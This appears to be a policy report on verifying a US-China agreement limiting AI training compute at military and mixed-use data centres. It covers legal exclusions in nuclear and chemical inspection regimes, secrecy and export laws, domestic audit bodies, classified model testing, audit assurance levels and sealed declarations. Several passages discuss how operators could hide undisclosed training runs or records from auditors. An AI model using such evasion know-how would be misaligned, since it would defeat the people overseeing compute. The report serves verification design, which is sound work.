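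Unlike the model protocol for states without nuclear weapons, the American version has a national security exclusion. Article 1(b) lets the United States set the protocol aside wherever inspectors would gain access to activities "of direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) claims that the United States has sole discretion over this decision, and assigns it to the department or agency whose work is at stake. The Pentagon would therefore decide for Pentagon sites, subject to the President's authority.

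In April 2002, the American ambassador to the IAEA wrote to the agency explaining how Washington interpreted the exclusion clause. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) reports that the ambassador called the exclusion a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody else could challenge or review, and announced "full and repeated use" of it. The Senate made conformity with the letter part of its consent to ratification. Linton Brooks, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, assured the Senate that officials would not use the exclusion merely to avoid inconvenience. That limit depends on the officials' restraint because there is no outside review.

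Most exclusions take effect before an inspector travels. The United States declares only unclassified activities that it is willing to let the IAEA check, and inspectors mostly visit declared locations. According to the State Department, the IAEA knows and accepts that the United States will leave some nuclear material and activities undeclared, including some at locations in the civilian programme. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a declaration is accurate without learning whether it is complete.

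Under the 2006 act implementing the protocol, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance, or let the IAEA inspect one. The protocol had left this decision to the executive branch. No one may use the act as authority to show the IAEA classified information.

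US government staff must accompany inspectors at all times. Nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism may not enter the United States to inspect. China is not so designated, so this rule would not exclude a Chinese inspector. The United States can still reject any inspector within three months of the agency's notice, and Hirsch points out that the protocol's rejection procedure does not require a reason.

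Before the government adds a site to its declaration, every agency with a security interest must examine it, and Congress must have 60 days' notice. The President must also assess at least every five years whether inspections are exposing secrets. Environmental sampling, in which inspectors test air, soil or surfaces for nuclear traces, is allowed only if the President finds that it would help detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code rules out "setting a good example" as a justification.

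Terms like these would put the planned military hall at Fort Bliss off limits. They could also close Carlyle's commercial halls to inspectors if the Army decided that a visit would reveal too much about the base. Article 1(c) of the protocol lets the government instead use managed access to show inspectors the civilian part of an installation that mixes civilian and security work. The agreed measures include covering computers and logging them off. Nuclear inspectors can usually accept this because they come to look at nuclear material, but it would hinder AI inspectors, who would need to check the computers themselves.

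The protocol also had a less demanding purpose than an AI agreement would. The United States told the IAEA that it expected visits to American sites to help the agency improve its methods for finding secret programmes elsewhere. The protocol does not limit American weapons, so nobody uses it to check compliance with such a limit. An AI agreement with China would have to show whether both countries were complying, and neither could rely on it if the other could exclude any site without explanation.

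### Chemical weapons and submarine fuel

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no comparable national security exclusion. It bans the weapons everywhere, so it has to cover military bases. A state may protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection, but it has no right to refuse the inspection.

Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. Another provision bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the country to a foreign laboratory. Both provisions bind American officials, but neither changes US obligations to the other parties to the convention. A president who used section 307 to refuse a valid challenge inspection would therefore violate the convention, even though the refusal was legal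 under American law.

The nuclear exclusion creates no such conflict because the IAEA agreed to it. But it is easier to invoke, because a single department can do so, while the chemical act requires a decision by the President. As with the chemical act, a legislature could add an exclusion when it writes the law implementing an AI treaty that has none. That law could also ban taking computer logs out of the country, much like the ban on exporting samples. A negotiator would have good reason to ask for the draft implementing law before signing.

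Nuclear safeguards in states without nuclear weapons include an exception for military uses other than explosives. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a "non-proscribed military activity". The main example is fuel for submarine reactors. The state must inform the IAEA, promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree with the agency on when inspections will stop and how the state will report.

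The IAEA still receives figures for the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Its consent covers timing, procedure and reporting, but it neither approves the military activity nor receives classified information about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

Brazil and Australia are the main tests of the exception. Brazil is building its own nuclear-powered submarine and will make the fuel. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, replaces paragraph 14 with "special procedures" for naval propulsion, and Brazil opened talks with the IAEA about them in 2022. Because Brazil controls the whole fuel cycle, the parties have to agree on the stage at which uranium stops being ordinary civilian material. Inspectors can follow the uranium through the fuel factory if that stage is when the fuel enters the submarine, but they lose sight of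 it sooner if the stage is earlier.

Australia began talks in 2023 over the submarines it plans to acquire under its AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain. It will receive the reactors as sealed units containing highly enriched uranium, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The reactor designs are American and British secrets, so Australia could not simply show them to inspectors. China has objected that the exception should not cover a transfer of weapons-grade material from nuclear-armed states. The reactors need no refuelling during the submarines' life of about 33 years, so the fuel could be outside normal inspection for that long.

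An AI agreement could copy the basic arrangement. A government would withdraw a stated number of chips from inspection for defence work, report their type and total capacity, and return them to inspection afterwards. This would resemble the capped exemption described earlier, with a public record of the chips withdrawn. It would also suit a state-backed campus in Abu Dhabi, where the host might be willing to admit inspectors but American suppliers own some of the secrets.

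Inspectors can measure returned uranium and compare it with what left. Counting returned chips would show that the government had not lost or sold any, but not how it had used them. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other, and the model may already be running somewhere else. An AI version of paragraph 14 would therefore need a cap on withdrawn chips low enough that the parties could accept any use of them.

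### Laws that bind a willing host

The American nuclear and chemical statutes would not apply to AI inspectors. Several general laws would, even if the government invited the inspectors in.

One legal limit is the law on classified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three conditions for access: a favourable security determination, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that officials have decided the person requires the information for an authorised governmental function. Foreign citizens ordinarily cannot obtain a full clearance. A treaty inspector would therefore be unable to read the job logs of a classified cluster, even with an undisputed right to enter the room.

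The government could remove or cover the secrets before a visit, or release the few facts that inspectors needed, as it does with El Capitan's hardware. Nuclear weapon design information is harder to release because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects it separately, as Restricted Data. El Capitan's workload contains a great deal of this information, so inspectors checking its use would face both sets of rules.

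Export law can apply even if the inspectors take nothing home. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country. Section 734.15 lists "visual or other inspection" as a form of release if it reveals technology the regulations control. An engineer's spoken answer to an inspector's question can count too. The arms export regulations have a similar rule for military equipment.

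A walk past closed racks would normally reveal little, but an open cabinet, a network diagram or a maintenance manual might reveal controlled information to a specialist. Whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the person's nationality. An operator might need one for a Chinese member of an international team but not for a French one. The Commerce Department already has a licence exception for items for official use by the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate, and it could write a similar one for AI inspectors.

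Private operators have a constitutional protection that government-owned sites lack. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court applied it to workplace safety inspections. If the owner refuses entry, an inspector generally needs a warrant. To get one for a routine inspection, the authorities need only show that they chose the site under neutral criteria, even if they have no evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing and mining, but it has kept that category small.

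The 1998 chemical weapons act follows the same division. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. A rival government's suspicion might not satisfy a judge, especially if the rival would not reveal how it got its information. No federal law currently makes it a crime to exceed an AI training limit, so Congress would have to create that offence before a judge could issue a criminal warrant on this ground.

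The model Additional Protocol addresses this kind of conflict. At certain locations, a state that is "unable to provide" access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Hirsch explains that states are usually unable to provide access because the location is privately owned, and that the negotiators meant the phrase to cover only conflicts with a country's fundamental law, so a government should not be able to keep inspectors out by passing an ordinary statute. An AI agreement could use the same wording and name the substitutes for access in advance, such as power records or the chip supplier's sales records.

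European law gives owners less room to resist. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an AI Office inspection, the judge checks that any force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but European law bars the judge from reviewing whether the inspection is necessary. If someone obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the Office and, where appropriate, ask the police or a similar force to assist.

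Chinese law defines secrets more broadly. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defence and the armed forces, science and technology, and the economy, and the state secrecy authority can add other matters. Officials can provide secrets to foreign organisations only under state procedures. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign body, with up to life imprisonment in the gravest cases. An engineer at a state-backed data centre would take a serious risk by answering an inspector's question without written clearance.

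Two other Chinese laws could limit a visit. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate may not count as either, but a cautious operator would still seek approval. The law on protecting military installations requires permission from the responsible authorities to enter military zones or take photographs in them. Similar secrecy concerns prolonged the dispute over American audits of Chinese companies, which involved accounting papers rather than military sites.

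These laws restrict the Chinese state less than they restrict its employees, because the authorities can approve a disclosure that would otherwise be a crime. The inspecting party, however, may be unable to tell whether officials classified a log because it contained a military secret or because it recorded a violation.

### What an agreement could change

The difficulty of removing a limit depends on where it comes from.

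| Limit | Legal source | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to most US classified information | Executive order | The President can amend the order or release particular facts |
| Access to US nuclear weapon data | Atomic Energy Act | Congress can amend the act |
| Showing controlled technology to foreigners | US export regulations | The responsible department can grant a licence or write an exception |
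| Entry to private US premises without consent | Fourth Amendment | Neither a treaty nor a statute can remove the protection, but Congress can create a warrant procedure |
| Access to Chinese state secrets | National statute | The authorities can approve a disclosure, and the legislature can amend the law |
| The EU AI Act's military exclusion | EU regulation, based partly on the founding treaties | EU legislators can reword it within the treaties' limits |

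The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution. A treaty can override an earlier American statute, but only if courts can apply it without further legislation. An inspection treaty would usually need an implementing law anyway, to give judges a warrant procedure and set penalties for obstruction.

The United States took more than ten years to bring its Additional Protocol into force, even though the agreement let the government exclude any site it considered sensitive. The United States signed the protocol in June 1998, the Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. China could probably move faster, because the Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies treaties that depart from existing statutes and can also amend most of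 those statutes.

An informal understanding between the two presidents would depend on powers they already have. The American president could have officials remove secrets from a government-owned data hall, order the armed forces to admit escorted inspectors to it, and arrange the export licences. He could not send the inspectors into a private company's data hall if the company objected.

However, the company can agree to inspections in its contract, and on military land the Army is the landlord. Congress limited this approach for chemical inspections by barring agencies from requiring contractors to waive constitutional rights to get a federal contract, but no equivalent rule covers AI. The Dugway lease is still unsigned, so the Army could write an inspection clause into it. Adding one after signing would require the tenant's agreement.

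## Audits by a country's own independent bodies

An American auditor with a Top Secret clearance and a need to know can read the job logs of a classified cluster, but foreign inspectors ordinarily cannot. A defence ministry that refuses to admit foreigners to a military computing hall might therefore accept a domestic audit and let the auditors tell a treaty partner whether the hall complied with the agreed rule. The partner's confidence in the audit would depend on how much the auditors could see and whether they were free to report a violation.

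Four bodies already do comparable work in classified settings. The US Defense Department's inspector general investigates the department from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal agency, advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. None has a mandate specific to AI compute.

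| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Who clears its staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence inspector general | The President, with Senate approval | The Defense Department | Unclassified reports, and redacted versions of classified ones |
| GAO | The President, advised by a congressional commission, with Senate approval, for 15 years | The federal clearance system, though agencies control entry to their most restricted programmes | Unclassified reports, and redacted versions of classified ones |
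| Nuclear safety board | The President, with Senate approval | The Secretary of Energy | Recommendations and reports, without classified or otherwise protected information |
| British commissioner | The Prime Minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | The British government's vetting service | An annual report, from which the Prime Minister can remove sensitive parts |

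The Defense and Energy Departments decide which auditors may see their own secrets. An official could delay an audit by taking a long time to clear the auditors.

### The defence inspector general and the GAO

The head of a federal department normally may not stop its inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, according to statutory text that the DoD Office of Inspector General reproduces. The Defense Department is an exception under Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Its inspector general comes under the secretary's control when an audit needs information about operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may then halt the audit, deny access or block a subpoena if he determines that national security requires it.

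Almost any audit of a classified AI cluster would fall into one of those categories. If the secretary intervenes, the inspector general has 30 days to tell several congressional committees, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons. The chips in a 100-megawatt hall could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 40 days or less, so the run could be over before Congress received an explanation. A foreign government would receive the explanation only if Congress chose to pass it on.

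The President can also dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the defence inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Evidence can reach Congress without an audit. U.S. law lets employees and contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, report an "urgent concern" meant for Congress to the defence inspector general. A technician at an NSA site could use this channel to report a training run, but only if the run broke existing American law or the technician could show some other serious abuse.

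GAO is further from the President's control. Only impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General. If an agency withholds records, the Comptroller General can formally demand them, report the refusal to the President and Congress after 20 days, and sue 20 days after that. But the Comptroller General cannot sue over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over some other records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations. GAO could therefore sue the Army for records about a computing cluster used for logistics, but it probably could not sue the NSA for records about one used for intelligence.

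In practice, the threat of a lawsuit has given GAO little leverage. GAO sued Vice President Cheney in 2002 for the records of an energy task force, and a federal court dismissed the case because the Comptroller General lacked standing. In June 2026 Senator Gary Peters said that the White House budget office was refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, at least 10 of them required by law, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026). The nominee for the budget office's second-highest post replied that GAO had seven times as many employees as his office and had sent it 50 open inquiries. A defence agency with secrets to protect could resist GAO more easily than a civilian office that cites its workload.

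Either body could examine how the Army runs its part of the complex planned at Fort Bliss. The bodies' access to Carlyle's commercial halls would depend largely on the lease, since the company would be a tenant and not necessarily a defence contractor.

### The British commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the British commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, a broader right of access. The intelligence agencies must give him all the documents and information he requires, and access to their computer systems. Ministers have no power like that in section 408 to halt his inspections. However, he must not act in a way that would harm national security or jeopardise an intelligence operation.

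Unlike the American bodies, the commissioner can also put pressure on the agencies through their surveillance warrants. He and his fellow judges must approve most of these warrants before they take effect, so an agency that obstructs an inspection risks losing approvals it needs for its daily work.

In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner's office about serious problems in a computer environment where it kept intercepted data, including weak control over how long staff held it. The commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, responded that MI5 would have to meet a higher standard of proof before the judges approved further warrants. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies found that the failings dated from late 2014.

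Regular inspections with full legal access had therefore missed a problem inside a computer system for more than four years, until the agency disclosed it. Auditors of an AI cluster would face a similar difficulty if they relied on the operator to explain its own logs. The warrant system does suggest a way to discourage operators from refusing to cooperate. Each year's allocation of computing to an exempt military hall could require the approval of an auditor, who could withhold it if the operator had hidden records.

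### The nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. It is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the Energy Department's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities, which are at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Its technical staff work permanently at five of the sites, including the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the board also reviews the design of each new facility before construction starts. A similar review would be useful for a data centre whose wiring and cooling are hard to inspect later.

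The board's right of access is unusually strong on paper. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the department to give "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, staff and information the board considers necessary. The secretary may deny information only to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties. A secretary who refuses a written request must say so in writing, and both the secretary and the board must report the refusal to Congress in January or July.

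The board can make formal recommendations to the Energy Department but cannot give it orders. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation publicly, and if he rejects one twice, he must explain his decision to Congress. The department followed this procedure with little friction for most of three decades.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the sites, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The order also let the department decide what the board needed to see, and withheld draft documents from the board. In April 2019, board member Joyce Connery said that officials at one site had twice in a row kept the board's staff out of meetings (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

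Congress responded in December 2019 by amending the statute. It replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", limited the secretary to the two grounds for denial, and introduced the twice-yearly reports. It also extended access to facilities of every hazard level and confirmed that the board could receive internal deliberations as long as it did not publish them. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) later concluded that some of the original order's restrictions had no basis even in the older, weaker statute. In 2022, at Congress's direction, the department and the board signed an agreement on how access would work.

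The repair worked at first. On 1 July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that it had no denials to report from the previous six months. But the board had already lost its quorum, which requires three of its five seats to be filled. It fell to two members in January 2025 and one in October. The remaining member, Patricia Lee, will finish her term in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO had warned that a single member could neither issue formal recommendations nor hold hearings. As of July 2026 the President had announced no nominees, although the White House had asked Congress for a slightly larger budget for the board.

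Access problems grew over the same months. In its January report, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) still counted no formal denials, but it described how the department had delayed one of its reviews. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test nuclear materials without setting off a chain reaction. While they waited, officials conditionally approved an exemption from safety rules that the department's own expert analysis had found technically unjustifiable. A legal right that covers only outright refusals would not cover this kind of delay.

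On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent the department's field offices a memorandum on how to deal with the board. They argued that the board is an advisory body and that Congress limited it to standards already in force at defence nuclear facilities. They concluded that the department need not share draft rules, the President's and secretary's confidential deliberations, or information about weapon safety or about other buildings on the same sites. They instructed staff who doubted whether a request fell within the board's authority to provide nothing until headquarters had reviewed it.

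In a letter of 29 April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law lets it decide what information it needs. The officials had also quoted the rule that the board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapon information it needs for its own work. The board has the stronger case on the wording of the statute, particularly on draft documents, which Congress addressed in 2019. The department is right that the board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings. The two sides disagree about who decides whether a given document concerns such a building, and the access provisions do not specify who settles that dispute.

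By July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) had reported eight explicit denials of access in six months and its most serious access problems since 1988. Officials had blacked out passages about other facilities in reports from Nevada. The board had been unable to review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. The secretary had not answered its April letter. That month the board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

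The statute was the same in 2026 as in early 2025, when the board had no complaints, so its access evidently depended on the department's goodwill as well as the law. The Nevada redactions also illustrate a risk for mixed-use computing sites. If auditors may see only records about "AI training", the operator will probably decide which jobs count as training and remove the rest. A remit that covers every chip in a named building would reduce disputes over what auditors may see.

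The board's existing remit does not cover AI computing facilities. It can oversee nuclear facilities at Lawrence Livermore, but not the El Capitan supercomputer, which simulates warheads but is housed in a computer building. Congress would have to assign AI inspections to a new body or widen the mandate of an existing one.

### Classified testing of AI models

The US government has begun to assess AI in secret, though it tests models and not the facilities that run them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may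 then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order's section on this process cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

Several critics object that nobody outside the government checks the results. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order gives GAO no role and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. GAO could still ask for the records, because an executive order cannot repeal its statutory powers, but the NSA's leading role would make it easier for the President to invoke the intelligence exception. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* includes a colleague's concern that government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. The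 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

The case for keeping the tests secret is reasonable. Hickok acknowledges that an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do well on them. Neither concern is a reason to keep the tests from reviewers with clearances.

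The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the classified tests, at roughly $30–75 million in the first year, with the NSA's director still making the final decision. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and AI developers do not fund them. But the Defense Department sponsors them, so although they could credibly check a company's model for the Pentagon, they would not be independent auditors of the Pentagon's own computing facilities.

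An audit of a defence site must also consider the company that supplies the model. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). If a supplier can change a model after an audit, the findings may no longer apply, so auditors would have to record which version was running and who could alter it. A ministry that shares the Pentagon's concern may also cut suppliers off from its systems, which would leave auditors with no supplier records to compare with the ministry's.

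### What level of assurance a classified site could reach

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word, at the second they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. The levels differ in whether auditors could discover undisclosed training, which is the main concern for an agreement limiting training runs.

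| Level | What auditors get | Undisclosed training they could detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing one system from outside, with some internal information | None | Available |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | None | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years of access to all models and computing accounts, and authority to examine anything | Major runs | Possibly early 2027 |
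| 4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced visits and several separate teams | Even relatively small runs | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set dates for the top two levels. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of a large data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at a defence site.

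A classified site could reach the first two levels with existing legal tools. Cleared auditors could test a model inside the secure network, read a sample of the logs and interview staff without taking anything out. They could then confirm that the training runs they examined had stayed under an agreed limit, though they could not rule out another run in a part of the cluster they had not sampled.

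Level 3 auditors may examine any system or decision, but section 408 lets the secretary stop the defence inspector general's audits, so the law would have to change for the inspector general to do this work. Level 3 also requires that someone other than the audited organisation pay the auditors. Congress could meet both conditions by creating a separate body with its own budget and the nuclear board's access rights. That body could detect a large secret run, provided the site's monitoring equipment was sound and nobody had tampered with the chips before delivery.

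Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that it might eventually be used to verify cooperation between the United States and China. They expect it to need government involvement, and possibly security clearances and auditors from more than one country. A domestic body could carry out the technical checks at a classified site but could not supply foreign auditors. If a treaty required them, a site like El Capitan could not reach level 4, because the clearance rules keep foreign inspectors out.

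Refusals to share information also need different treatment at a classified site. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without adequate justification. A government agency can nearly always cite secrecy, often truthfully. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, whatever the reason. If auditors of a military computing hall did the same, they would tell a treaty partner which racks or weeks of logs they had not seen, without having to accuse anyone of cheating.

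### Why a foreign government might not be persuaded

The inspected government appoints the auditors, grants their security clearances and often pays them. A rival government would have to trust these auditors without seeing their evidence. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify even the AI systems those governments use themselves. A rival has more reason to be sceptical, because an auditor who reported a violation at a secret military site would be helping an adversary, and some auditors would consider it patriotic to keep quiet.

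The United States would have at least as much trouble accepting an audit by China's own auditors. The National Audit Office works under the Chinese premier, and the armed forces' auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Auditors who exposed a decision by the leadership to break an agreement would have little protection. The United States could offer a body with more legal independence, but China might see little difference, because a US president has dismissed inspectors general without the required notice.

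Domestic audits would be more credible abroad if auditors reported refused requests to the other government as well as to their own legislature. The nuclear board's July report to Congress lists each denied request with its date and the department's stated reason, and reveals no weapon secrets. An agreement could require auditors of exempt computing halls to send a similar list to the other government within days. Officials could then hide a halted audit from that government only with the auditors' help, so it would still be relying on the auditors' honesty.

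## Setting the terms of a visit to a mixed-use site

A government that does not trust its rival's auditors will want to send foreign or international inspectors instead. The two sides then have to agree on every stage of the visit, from the host's declaration to the wording of the report. The most detailed model is the procedure for challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which sets most of its deadlines in hours. Inspectors for a challenge inspection would come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention.

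### What the host declares

A declaration can list whole campuses, single halls or individual servers. A host (the inspected party) that gives only a total for each campus reveals little, but inspectors would have to count every chip to test the figure. A list that gives each server's hall, rack and serial number lets inspectors check a random sample of entries in person. But it would also show a rival how the host divides its computing between civilian and military work.

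Harack and colleagues point out that a declaration makes violations easier to detect, because inspectors need only find a discrepancy with it. They also suggest limiting the number and complexity of the declarations a state may submit, so that the state cannot overwhelm inspectors with detail.

The host can also identify in advance the places where it will want restrictions. The IAEA's Additional Protocol encourages states to do this but does not require it. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that some governments called the idea impractical, while the agency's staff said it had helped avoid surprises in field trials. At a mixed-use site, identifying the military hall in advance would avoid a dispute when inspectors arrive, but it would confirm to a rival which building matters most.

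### Sealed declarations

A host that is unwilling to hand over a detailed list at once can seal it and reveal it in steps. Harack and colleagues describe this method, which Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed for treaty declarations in 2019. The host writes an entry for each hall or server, adds a long random number to each entry, and puts the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can work back from the string to the entry, and changing one digit of the entry produces a different string. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely entries, such as the coordinates of every known base, and checking whether the strings match.

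The host next combines the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A list of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds. The host gives the final string to the other government on the day the agreement begins. To reveal one entry later, the host hands over that entry, its random number and the ten other strings needed to recompute the final string. The other government can then check that the entry was on the original list without learning anything about the other 1,023. The host can add blank entries to hide how many sites it has.

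The two governments could open commercial halls in the first year and military ones later. They could also start with a long delay between sealing the host's list of locations and opening it, then shorten the delay as they gained confidence in each other. The host avoids revealing all its locations before it knows whether its rival will keep the agreement. The inspecting party has to wait, but the host cannot change the list in the meantime.

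The host cannot change a sealed list, but the list may still be false. Harack and colleagues warn that a false declaration could go undetected for a long time if nobody opens entries at random or picks suspicious ones. The inspecting party therefore needs the right to choose some entries itself, and it should also be able to request the entry for a specific location. If satellite images showed a large new cooling plant, for example, it would send the coordinates, and the host would have to open the entry for that location. A host with no such entry would have to admit to an undeclared site or show that the building contained no AI chips.

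### Choosing the site and giving notice

For a routine inspection, the inspecting party picks a site from the declaration and does not have to justify its choice. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but the requesting state must name the suspected violation and provide appropriate information to support its suspicion. Providing that information may expose an intelligence source.

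The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must do so within 12 hours, with the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither of the two states in the dispute may vote, and an absent member in effect supports the inspection. The rule protects the requesting state well, but the United States and China could not copy it in a bilateral agreement because there would be no other members to vote.

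The later deadlines run from the team's arrival at an agreed point of entry, such as an airport.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the perimeter and begins to monitor the exits |
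| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives the team access inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to more time |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host receives the draft final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

With the minimum notice, a host that takes all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors outside for 120 hours after it learns the location. Nobody has to record the traffic leaving the site for the first 24 hours, and the inspectors may be unable to watch the gates themselves for the first 48. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the OPCW had no confidence in hosts' own traffic records.

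Declared sites have a faster timetable. At a declared chemical plant, the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours and enters after a briefing of no more than three hours. An AI agreement could also set a faster timetable for declared sites, since the two sides can agree on the perimeter and restrictions long before anyone requests a visit.

The IAEA's much shorter notice periods were a compromise. Algeria wanted at least 36 hours' notice for every location, and Egypt wanted at least 48. The agency's staff argued that an inspector already inside a control room should not have to wait a day to see what was behind a door. In field trials, inspectors already on a site had reached another part of it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

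Longer notice gives the host of a mixed-use site time to cover military equipment, find escorts and obtain a warrant if the owner objects. It also increases the inspecting party's risk of losing evidence, and even two hours' notice is too long for computer files. An agreement could require the host to stop deleting logs and moving servers as soon as it receives notice, but give it a day or two to prepare the building.

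Travel can also cause delays. At a 2002 workshop described in Tucker's report, 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but the two available airlines could each seat only ten per flight. The experts recommended sending a small advance team with enough people to watch every entrance, plus one more person.

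### Agreeing on the perimeter

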